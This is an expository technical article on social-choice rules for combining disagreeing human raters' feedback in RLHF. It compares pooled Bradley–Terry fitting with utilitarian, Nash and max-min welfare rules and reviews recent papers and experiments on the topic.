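# Utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules for combining diverse human feedback in RLHF

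## How RLHF combines people who disagree when no rule is chosen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for turning a language model that continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they pick. But raters often disagree about how blunt or detailed an answer should be, or when the model should refuse. Anyone who trains one model for everybody therefore combines many people's preferences into one, whether or not they see this as a decision. Welfare economics offers three well-known rules for doing so: maximise the sum of people's utilities (the utilitarian rule), maximise the utility of whoever is worst off (the egalitarian or max-min rule), or maximise the product of the utilities (the Nash rule). Ordinary RLHF isn't designed to apply any of these, but the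 way the training works still results in a rule.

### The training pipeline

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning: they train a pretrained model on example answers, which gives them a starting model. Raters then see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to these marks. A reward model is a function r that gives every answer a score. The usual fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

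P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If A and B have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If A's score is higher by 2, the rater picks A 88% of the time, and if it is higher by 5, 99.3% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

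Last comes policy training. The policy is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and developers adjust it to maximise

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the ideal case, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. A low λ therefore turns a small gap in reward into a large gap in behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model.

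RLHF pools people's comparisons by training the reward model on all of them together, without identifying who made each one. The Bradley–Terry model is a sensible description of one person whose choices are a little noisy, but when it is fitted to comparisons from many people, it treats their disagreement as if it were one person's noise.

### Average choices are not average utilities

Take one prompt with two answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 reward units and 40% prefer B by 5, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Someone in the larger group picks A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and someone in the smaller group picks A with probability σ(−5) = 0.007. A random rater therefore picks A with probability

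0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.531.

With enough data, the pooled reward model reproduces that share exactly by giving A a reward ln(0.531/0.469), or about 0.125, higher than B's. But B's average utility is 0.8 units higher than A's, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8. Policy training can then enlarge the mistake. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability, the trained model chooses A 53% of the time with λ = 1, 78% with λ = 0.1, and more than 99% with λ = 0.02.

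The reversal happens because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. Once the smaller group picks B nearly every time, a stronger preference for B barely changes the data. The table holds the preferences of the 60% fixed and varies only how strongly the 40% prefer B.

| Strength of the 40%'s preference for B | Pooled chance of choosing A | Pooled reward gap, A over B | Average utility gap, A over B |
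|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.547 | 0.19 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.125 | −0.8 |
| 50 | 0.528 | 0.114 | −18.8 |

Fitting the same data more cleverly would not help, because a population in which everybody mildly prefers A, by 0.125, also produces 53.1%, and there A is the utilitarian choice. More generally, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no procedure can always recover the ordering by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it gets. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training suppresses the subject. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

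The utilitarian case against pooling assumes that people choose more consistently when they have more at stake, but comparisons alone cannot establish this. In practice, "prefers B by 5" means "picks B 99.3% of the time", and a person may choose that consistently because the matter is important to them, because they are well informed, or because they are stubborn.

### The hidden Borda count

With three or more answers, one score per answer usually cannot match every pairwise share, and the fit has to compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues identified the compromise for RLHF, though the algebra goes back to Zermelo in the 1920s. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives, for every answer y,

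average over opponents z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z.

The right-hand side is the normalised Borda count of y, which is the chance that y beats a randomly drawn opponent. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so the pooled reward ranks answers exactly as the Borda voting rule does. This holds if data are unlimited, each answer's score can vary independently of the others, and the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

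For example, suppose 60% of people rank A above B above C, 40% rank B above C above A, and nobody makes errors. If A and B are the only answers, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. If C is added, A still wins 60% of the time against a random opponent, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, or 70% on average. B now gets the highest reward, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Both groups place C directly below B, so C could be a clumsier paraphrase of B, and Halpern and colleagues point out that sampling from a language model produces many such near-duplicates. If developers first reduce each pair to a majority verdict, they get another voting rule, Copeland's, which scores each answer by the number of pairwise majorities it wins.

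Siththaranjan and colleagues also interpret the Borda count as the average, over people, of an answer's percentile within each person's own range of utilities, whereas the utilitarian rule averages the utilities themselves. Percentiles reduce the influence of extreme preferences, which hurts the Pell Grant students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The two rules rank answers the same way if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each, which roughly means that no answer divides people more than another.

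### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage with what they call distortion. They take the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach if the developer knew everyone's utilities, and divide it by the average utility of the policy that the training method produces. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, so 1 is perfect. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), and that β is the same for everyone. When β is high, people choose consistently. They treat one prompt at a time, let the number of raters grow without limit, and hold the trained policy and the ideal one to the same maximum KL divergence from the starting model.

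Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 for large β. The proof builds a population in which a small minority gives one special answer a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the majority gives every other answer a tiny utility and the special one 0. The group sizes make every pairwise comparison a 50–50 split. The special answer is worth more on average by the factor in the formula, yet the data look like coin flips and no method can find it.

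| Method | No limit on leaving the starting model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially in β; unbounded for some ways of pairing answers |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about β/2 | about β/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback does not use a reward model. It sets up a game in which two policies compete to give the answer raters prefer, and trains towards the equilibrium, a policy that no permitted rival beats on average. The name refers to this Nash equilibrium, not to the Nash rule for multiplying utilities. Gölz and colleagues suggest β ≈ 4.6 as a plausible value, at which a person choosing between their best and worst answers picks the worst 1% of the time. The guarantee for Nash learning is then 2.34, and their upper bound for RLHF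 without a KL limit is the square of that, about 5.5.

The exponential result needs an odd set-up, in which raters see a very different mix of answers from the one the starting model produces. They mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the starting model almost never gives. The fitted rewards then describe how a and b fare against c. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to c, so it must choose between a and b using scores that misrepresent how they compare with each other. Where the two mixes match, Gölz and colleagues give only the milder lower bound of about β and leave the rest open.

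Even the method with the best worst-case guarantee can miss the utilitarian answer. On the 60/40 prompt, A wins 53% of comparisons, so Nash learning without a KL limit also chooses A. When the utilities are rescaled to fit the guarantee's assumptions, with each person's less-liked answer worth 0, A averages 0.24 and B averages 0.40, so the utilitarian rule would choose B. Choosing A gives a distortion of 1.67, well within the guarantee of 2.53 for β = 5.

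### Repairing the fit without names

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps the anonymous data and changes the loss. It first describes the bias in a form that is easier to interpret than the Borda count. If utilities are linear in some features of the answers and feature differences are normally distributed, the pooled fit is an average of people's preference vectors, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices. Decisive people get little weight because their choices have low variance. On the 60/40 prompt, the variance is 0.105 for a member of the larger group and 0.0066 for a member of the smaller one, a ratio of about sixteen.

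Aouad and colleagues' estimator scores the reward model only on whether it ranks the rater's chosen answer higher, not on the size of the gap. Minimising this loss makes the reward model match the majority's choice on each pair, as far as one set of scores can. If individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always favours the answer with the higher average utility, so the method recovers the utilitarian ordering. In the linear case, it finds the direction of the average preference vector but not its length. Because the loss is a step function and has no useful gradient for training, they use a smooth approximation that sharpens as training proceeds.

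They tested it on 200 simulated people, language-model personas built from long survey interviews, using 43,834 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. The angle between the estimated and the true average preference fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the true average ranking fell from about 12% to 8%. It is encouraging that the estimates improved even though the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly. But the assumption matters a lot, because it rules out a minority that cares much more than the majority. The 60/40 population violates it, and the sign estimator picks A there, as the other methods do.

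### What the 2026 work adds

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares pooling to picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. The two have the same effect on everyone's average welfare if utilities are linear, the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and the model answers with the fitted probabilities. In the 60/40 prompt, for example, the fitted model picks A 53.1% of the time, as a random rater would.

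Following random raters can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely and the rest lean mildly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in their four datasets of human choices (kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers), and the welfare losses were limited. In the chatbot data, which had 2,387 annotators, pooled RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would have. The utilitarian optimum also left some people worse off than random choice, so correcting the pooling error does not by itself protect everyone.

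Pooling raters' comparisons can even override unanimity, because real reward models compute scores from shared parameters and cannot score each answer independently. Earlier work showed that a linear reward model can rank an answer above one that every rater prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends this result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with bounded parameters. Disputed comparisons dominate the fit, and the model misranks the one pair on which all raters agree. Adding up the raters' utilities could never produce that ranking. The examples are artificial, and the paper also shows that linear models respect unanimity under idealised, evenly spread comparison data.

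### Keeping track of who said what

Richer data can get around the impossibility. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to identify the distribution of preference types in a population. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead uses the time raters take to decide as a measure of how strong their preferences are. If its model of decision times holds, this gives an unbiased estimate of the average reward, even when the raters are anonymous.

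The more direct remedy is to record who made each comparison, group people with similar preferences, and fit a reward function to each group. When Aouad and colleagues tried this kind of clustering on their personas, two clusters beat pooling, three or five did worse than two, and the sign estimator beat them all. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy rise from 46.9% to 67.9% with a separate reward model for each cluster, but they used only 60 simulated raters and very simple models.

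On the 60/40 prompt, fitting each group separately would recover the gaps of 2 and 5 that pooling hides. The developer then has two utilities instead of one pooled score, and must state explicitly how to combine them. Adding them, weighted by group size, selects B. Someone who cares more about the worst-off group, or about a balance between the groups, can use a different formula and defend it.

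## The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules and what each assumes

A developer who knows how much each group would gain from a policy still needs a formula for comparing policies. Economists call such a formula a social welfare function. It turns the groups' utilities, u₁ to uₙ, into one number to maximise. The utilitarian, Nash and max-min rules all belong to one family, the power means:

W_p = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

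The power mean W_p, defined here for positive utilities, connects the three rules. At p = 1, it is the ordinary average, which ranks policies the same way as the utilitarian sum. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), which ranks them the same way as the Nash product. As p approaches −∞, it approaches the smallest utility, which the egalitarian rule maximizes. A small gain to group i raises W_p in proportion to uᵢ^(p−1). If one group has half the utility of another, a small gain to the worse-off group counts the same as an equal gain to the other at p = 1, twice as much at p = 0 and four times as much at p = −1.

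Suppose two groups face three options. X gives them utilities of 10 and 1, Y gives 6 and 3, and Z gives 4 and 3.5.

| Rule | p | X = (10, 1) | Y = (6, 3) | Z = (4, 3.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (average) | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.75 | X |
| Nash (geometric mean) | 0 | 3.16 | 4.24 | 3.74 | Y |
| Max-min (smallest) | −∞ | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | Z |

Y wins when p is between about −2.4 and 0.52, Z wins when p is lower, and X wins when p is higher. A policy can also randomise between options, which gives each group the average of its utilities, but here no mixture beats the best single option under any of the three rules.

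### The arguments for each rule

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, take the family from the economist Hervé Moulin, who derives it from six axioms. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, explain the axioms in words:

- Monotonicity: welfare rises if one group gains and no group loses.
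- Symmetry: swapping the groups' names changes nothing.
- Independence of unconcerned groups: if two policies give a group the same utility, the size of that utility does not affect how the policies compare.
- The Pigou–Dalton principle: moving utility from a better-off group to a worse-off one, with the total unchanged, never lowers welfare.
- Scale independence: multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number preserves the ranking.
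- Continuity: tiny changes in utility do not make the ranking jump.

With three or more groups, continuity and independence imply that the ranking follows a sum with a separate term for each group. Symmetry makes every term the same function, scale independence makes that function a power function with exponent p or a logarithm, and Pigou–Dalton rules out p above 1. The axioms do not select a value of p, so each of the three rules needs its own argument.

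The best-known argument for summing utilities is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, the theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too and treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Society must then rank lotteries by the sum of individual utilities. Roughly, social utility can depend only on individual utilities, and the dependence must be linear because both are averages over a lottery's outcomes.

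The economist Peter Diamond criticized the assumption about society's preferences. If Ann and Bob both want an indivisible prize and it would be equally good for either to have it, Harsanyi's society is indifferent between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and the Nash and max-min rules also rank it higher when applied to expected utilities. Applying Harsanyi's theorem to RLHF is also difficult because, as Aouad and colleagues acknowledge, their utilities describe sure outcomes, while Harsanyi's describe choices between lotteries. The theorem doesn't justify adding up Bradley–Terry rewards, which measure only how consistently people choose.

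The Nash rule comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which two parties can agree on any of a set of outcomes, including lotteries, and get a fallback outcome if they fail to agree. Nash wanted a solution that is Pareto efficient, treats the parties symmetrically, does not depend on the unit or zero of each party's utility, and stays the same if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. The only solution that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback.

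To prove this, we can choose units and zeros so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). The utilities in every available outcome then add up to at most 2, since otherwise mixing a little of that outcome into (1, 1) would give a larger product. If every outcome with a total of at most 2 were available, symmetry and efficiency would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable ones cannot change the choice. Pooled RLHF violates this last condition, since adding a near-duplicate answer can reverse its ranking of two others.

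Max-min rests on the view that the worst-off group has first claim, however much other groups lose. Its technical flaw is that it can select an outcome that is not Pareto efficient. If a fourth option offered (9, 3.5), max-min would rank it equal to Z, even though group 1 would gain 5 and group 2 would lose nothing. The sum and the product avoid this because they rise whenever any group gains.

Leximin fixes the flaw by breaking ties with the second worst-off group, then the third, and so on. It therefore prefers (9, 3.5) to Z's (4, 3.5). But leximin is not continuous. If group 2's utility in Z rises from 3.5 to 3.5001, leximin switches back to Z, which lowers group 1's utility by 5. Developers estimate rewards from noisy data, so an error in the fourth decimal place could decide the outcome.

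A very negative p is a smoother substitute, because W_p is both continuous and Pareto efficient for any finite p. A bound in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* by Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) implies that, for two groups, the best policy at p = −69 gives the worst-off group at least 99% of the most it could get.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its comparisons exactly as they were, but it can still change the policy.

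| Change | X | Y | Z | Sum | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1) | (6, 3) | (4, 3.5) | X | Y | Z |
| Add 5 to both groups | (15, 6) | (11, 8) | (9, 8.5) | X | X | Z |
| Add 6 to group 2 only | (10, 7) | (6, 9) | (4, 9.5) | X | X | X |
| Multiply group 2 by 10 | (10, 10) | (6, 30) | (4, 35) | Z | Y | X |

The table covers choices between single options. If the policy can randomise, the Nash rule chooses X 62.5% of the time and Y otherwise under the common shift of 5. When group 2 alone gains 6, the max-min rule chooses X and Y equally often, which gives both groups an average of 8.

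The utilitarian sum requires a common unit, so that a gain of 1 means the same for each group, but no zero point. The Nash rule requires a zero point for each group but no common unit. The egalitarian max-min rule requires comparable levels, because it depends on which group is worse off. Zhong and colleagues report that, within the power-mean family, only the sum gives the same ranking when a different constant is added to each group's rewards, and only Nash does when each group's rewards are multiplied by a different positive factor.

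Comparisons put different groups' rewards in a common unit only if every group chooses with the same amount of noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying a group's rewards by ten changes its choice probabilities exactly as dividing its noise by ten would, so comparisons can't distinguish a group that cares more from one that answers more consistently. Aouad and colleagues, for example, assume equal noise for all users, and adding up fitted rewards as if they were utilities relies on the same assumption.

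### Setting the reward zero

Zhong and colleagues set the zero with a fixed constant, C₀. They write each group's reward as θ·φ + C₀, where φ is a list of numerical features of the answer, θ describes the group's preferences over those features, and C₀ is large enough to keep every reward positive. C₀ cancels from every comparison, but they acknowledge that different values can lead to different policies. In the example, any common shift above 4 switches the Nash rule's choice from Y to X. As C₀ grows, the ratios between utilities approach 1 and the product ranks policies more and more as the sum does, so a constant much larger than positivity requires makes the Nash rule nearly utilitarian.

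Using the same C₀ for everyone also assumes that an answer whose features are all zero is worth the same to each group. Re-centring the features by subtracting a vector v lowers each group's rewards by θ·v, which differs between groups. Each group's comparisons between answers stay the same, but the Nash and max-min choices may change.

The bargaining version of the Nash rule replaces each group's utility uᵢ with its gain over a fallback, uᵢ − dᵢ, and considers only policies that improve on the fallback for every group. Any constant added to all of a group's rewards then cancels in the subtraction. Zhong and colleagues give this formula without specifying a fallback. For a language model, an obvious candidate is the starting model, which makes dᵢ group i's average reward under that model.

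If the starting model is worth (3, 0.5), the products of gains are 3.5 for X, 7.5 for Y and 3 for Z, so Nash chooses Y. If it is worth (5, 0), Z is ruled out because it would make group 1 worse off, and Nash chooses X, with a product of 5 against 3 for Y. The rule thus favors a group that the starting model already serves well. This makes sense if the groups could insist on keeping the starting model, but it is harder to defend if group 1 is ahead only because it wrote more of the training text.

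Park and colleagues mention another zero point, each person's lowest reward. With only X, Y and Z available, this makes the Nash rule choose Y. If a terrible answer worth 0 to group 1 and −20 to group 2 is added, the rule switches to X, even though nobody would propose the new answer. Since a language model can produce almost any text, the worst answer is a poor zero point. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that one option is worth zero to everybody. A refusal might work as that option if every group minds refusals equally.

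### Averaging rewards or their exponentials

Park and colleagues use a family that a common shift does not affect:

L_p = (1/p) × ln((e^(p·r₁) + … + e^(p·rₙ)) / n).

L_p is the average reward at p = 0 and approaches the smallest reward as p approaches −∞. It allows negative rewards, and adding 5 to every reward adds 5 to L_p for every option, so the ranking stays the same. At p = −0.5, Y ranks first both before and after the shift. But L_p depends on the common unit. Multiplying all rewards by 10 puts Z first, whereas it would not change which option ranks first under a power mean. L_p also doesn't solve the problem of separate zeros. Park and colleagues' axiom allows a different shift for each group, but except at p = 0, the family satisfies it only when the shift is the same for all groups. Adding 6 to group 2's rewards alone still changes the top option from Y to X.

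L_p is the logarithm of the power mean of the exponentials e^r. At p = 0, this gives the identity

average of r₁, …, rₙ = ln(geometric mean of e^(r₁), …, e^(rₙ)).

For a single answer, the same calculation is therefore utilitarian if r measures utility and Nash if e^r does. Because rewards enter the ideal RLHF policy as exp(r/λ), training on the average reward produces the geometric mean of the policies that the groups would get separately, rescaled to sum to one, so an answer that one group's policy would almost never give also becomes rarer in the shared policy.

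The result can also depend on whether the developer combines the groups' rewards before or after averaging over answers. Park and colleagues combine the rewards for each answer and then average over answers, while Zhong and colleagues average each group's reward over all prompts and answers before combining the groups. Kim and colleagues analyse both versions. Suppose one model alternates between answers worth (10, 1) and (1, 10) to two groups, while another always gives answers worth (4, 4). Each group averages 5.5 with the first model, so the Nash rule ranks that model higher when applied to the averages. When applied to each answer, it ranks the second model higher, because the geometric mean of 10 and 1 is only 3.16, compared with 4 for the steady answers. Averaging first therefore lets groups take turns getting the better answer. The utilitarian rule gives the same result in either order.

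### Persons or groups

The formulas so far give each group equal weight, which Zhong and colleagues call a normative choice. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, use a weighted version,

W_p = (w₁u₁^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p), where the weights add up to 1.

A developer who wants people to count equally can set each group's weight to its share of the population. If group 1 contains a quarter of the people, the weighted averages are 3.25 for X, 3.75 for Y and 3.63 for Z, so the utilitarian choice moves from X to Y. The weighted Nash choice moves from Y to Z. The max-min choice is still Z because weights don't affect a minimum, so a group of ten people counts as much as a group of ten million.

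When each group gets equal weight, the result depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting group 2 into three identical groups has the same effect as giving it three-quarters of the weight. Ordinary RLHF often weights each comparison equally instead, so a rater who labels twice as many pairs gets twice the weight.

### When people misreport

All of this assumes that raters answer honestly. Park and colleagues give an example in which raters state how probable each of two answers should be. One rater favours the first answer by 60 to 40, and everyone else favours the second by 80 to 20. A max-min rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales, which produces 33% for the first answer. If the lone rater claims to favour it by 87 to 13, the result becomes the 60% that rater wanted. Misreporting has this effect however many other raters there are.

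Geometric averaging is harder to manipulate. With ten raters, the same lie raises the first answer only from 23% to 26%. To reach 60%, the rater would have to claim odds of about 15 million to one, which a developer could easily forbid.

Park and colleagues propose charging raters to discourage dishonest reports. Their mechanism chooses the distribution with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, then charges each rater for the extra distance that their report imposes on the others. Honesty is then each rater's best strategy, whatever the others do. The proof assumes that raters care only about the charge and how far the result is from their own view. The mechanism also needs someone who can impose charges, and Park and colleagues suggest governments or large AI companies.

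Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider such payments impractical in many settings and ask what is possible without them. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Neither Zhong and colleagues' method nor MaxMin-RLHF, a training method based on the max-min rule, is strategyproof. They construct a case for Zhong and colleagues' method in which one rater destroys almost all the achievable welfare by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

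Strategyproofness also limits the welfare a method can guarantee. With k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best average welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that any strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater can fail everyone else, and choosing between two options fails when both are bad.

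Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this with extra assumptions. They estimate each rater's preferences over features and take the median for each feature, allowing for estimation error. A rater above the median can't move it by exaggerating further. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, and the policy approaches the utilitarian optimum as raters and comparisons increase. But the result requires that a policy can reach any combination of feature values within a box. For text, this would mean an answer could be as brief and as detailed as anyone likes at the same time. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people on either side of it feel, so it suits populations without a minority with intense preferences.

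### Choosing p

One way to choose p is to infer it from decisions that people already trust. If an official chose Y over X and Z, p would lie between about −2.4 and 0.52, and further decisions would narrow the range. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of decisions needed grows logarithmically with the number of individuals if the weights are known, and slightly faster than linearly if they are not.

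Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on decisions they simulated, using values of p they chose and utility functions that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved in a food-donation service. The estimates approached the chosen values as the data grew and the noise fell, though p was harder to estimate when it was negative. The method can therefore recover p when decisions follow one, but real officials may not follow any single p, and a developer would still have to argue that the officials' past choices deserve copying.

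Kim and colleagues would instead give decision-makers a small portfolio of policies, so that for every p from −∞ to 1 at least one policy achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible welfare. In the example, Y alone achieves at least 81% for every p, but guaranteeing 90% requires all three options. In a simulated health programme deciding whom to contact, three policies were enough to guarantee 60%, and they differed visibly in which age and education groups they helped. Shapira, Xiong and Singh note in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that changing a non-linear rule normally means retraining the model, which is a practical reason to keep the set small.

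Kim and colleagues' limit on portfolio size grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest rewards, so it also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. In the example, that ratio is 10, and adding 5 to every utility reduces it to 2.5.

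## Training one model on the rewards of several groups

To apply any of these rules to a language model, developers need a reward function for each group and a way to train one policy on all of these rewards. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) provides both for the max-min rule, and later work uses its method as a baseline.

### Finding the groups and training for the worst-off

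The method requires a record of who made each comparison and a guess at the number of groups, but not a list of who belongs to which. It sorts annotators by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes all of that annotator's choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the annotators now assigned to it.

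Policy training begins once the assignments stop changing. At each step, the algorithm estimates the current policy's average reward under every group's reward model and finds the group with the lowest average. It then makes an ordinary RLHF update, including the KL penalty, using only that group's reward.

Suppose answer A is worth 1 to group 1 and nothing to group 2, and B is the reverse. The max-min policy gives each answer half the time. If the model gives A 60% of the time, group 2 is worse off, and the next update makes B more likely. If that update overshoots and A falls to 45%, group 1 becomes the worse-off group, and the following update makes A more likely again. Small steps keep the policy near 50%, but large steps or noisy estimates can keep it oscillating. Which group counts as worst off also depends on each reward model's zero point, which comparisons do not determine.

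### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. They score a policy for a group with the usual RLHF objective, using that group's own reward. The group's alignment gap is the score of the best policy for that group minus the score of the policy trained on a single reward fitted to all groups' data. The theorem gives a lower bound on this gap for a group with distinctive preferences. The bound rises as those preferences move further from everyone else's and as the group's share of the data falls, because the single reward reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities.

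The conference version corrects an error in an earlier proof of the lemma used to prove the theorem. The last step of the corrected proof still appears to leave one factor unsquared, which would change the size of the bound but not its direction.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests because of the score it uses. Each group has only one best policy under this score, so if two groups have different best policies, no single policy, including the max-min policy, can close the gap for both. The theorem is therefore an argument against using one model for everybody, but it cannot show that pooling is a worse way to train one model than max-min.

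### Tests with simulated annotators

The case for max-min over pooling has to come from experiments. In the smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min produced positive, short ones. This was an easy test because neither group cared about the other's criterion, so a short, positive review satisfied both.

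The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and groups with opposed preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. In one pair, one group preferred answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. With 30 training annotators from each group, the clustering step assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds.

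The pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices poorly when one group supplied most of the data. When the two groups supplied equal amounts, it predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. At a ratio of 2:1, its accuracy was 72.8% for the majority and 48.8% for the minority. At 10:1, it was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

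Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained policies won by each group's standard. The group that became the majority at 10:1 is listed first.

| Groups | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 data | Pooled, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
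| Concise / detailed | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

For the minority, max-min's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher than that of pooling on 10:1 data. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the max-min model on an even mix of annotators, so the fairer comparison is with pooling on 1:1 data. Max-min's lead over 1:1 pooling for the second group is 8 points in the first row and 2 or 3 in the others. A win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so these leads could easily be noise. The evidence that pooling uneven data does harm is stronger, since the harm appears in all three rows and in the reward models.

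### When a small group supplies little data

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares of the data. They found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before max-min brought it near parity with the majority.

Rewards are harder to estimate for groups that supply few comparisons, because a reward model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons it is trained on. If a minority supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model is trained on 100 and the majority's on 9,900, so the minority's error is about ten times as large. If the minority is also the worst-off group, max-min trains the policy on the least reliable reward model.

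Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to describe every group's preferences with the same few traits, such as a liking for brevity. They write group u's preference vector as θᵤ = Bwᵤ, where the columns of B describe the traits and wᵤ gives the group's weight on each. They use everyone's comparisons to fit B, so they need a group's own comparisons only to estimate its few weights. They then train the model under the max-min rule, with a deduction for uncertainty in the rewards.

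However, their error bound for each group is too strong. It shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, regardless of how many came from that group. Taken literally, it would apply even to a group that supplied no comparisons, whose weights could not be estimated from the data.

The experiments are more informative and cover two tasks. In a new version of the film-review task, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority put 70% of its weight on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. In the other task, which used school mathematics problems, both groups put 20% of their weight on a correct answer. The majority put the rest on brevity and the minority on step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score.

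| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

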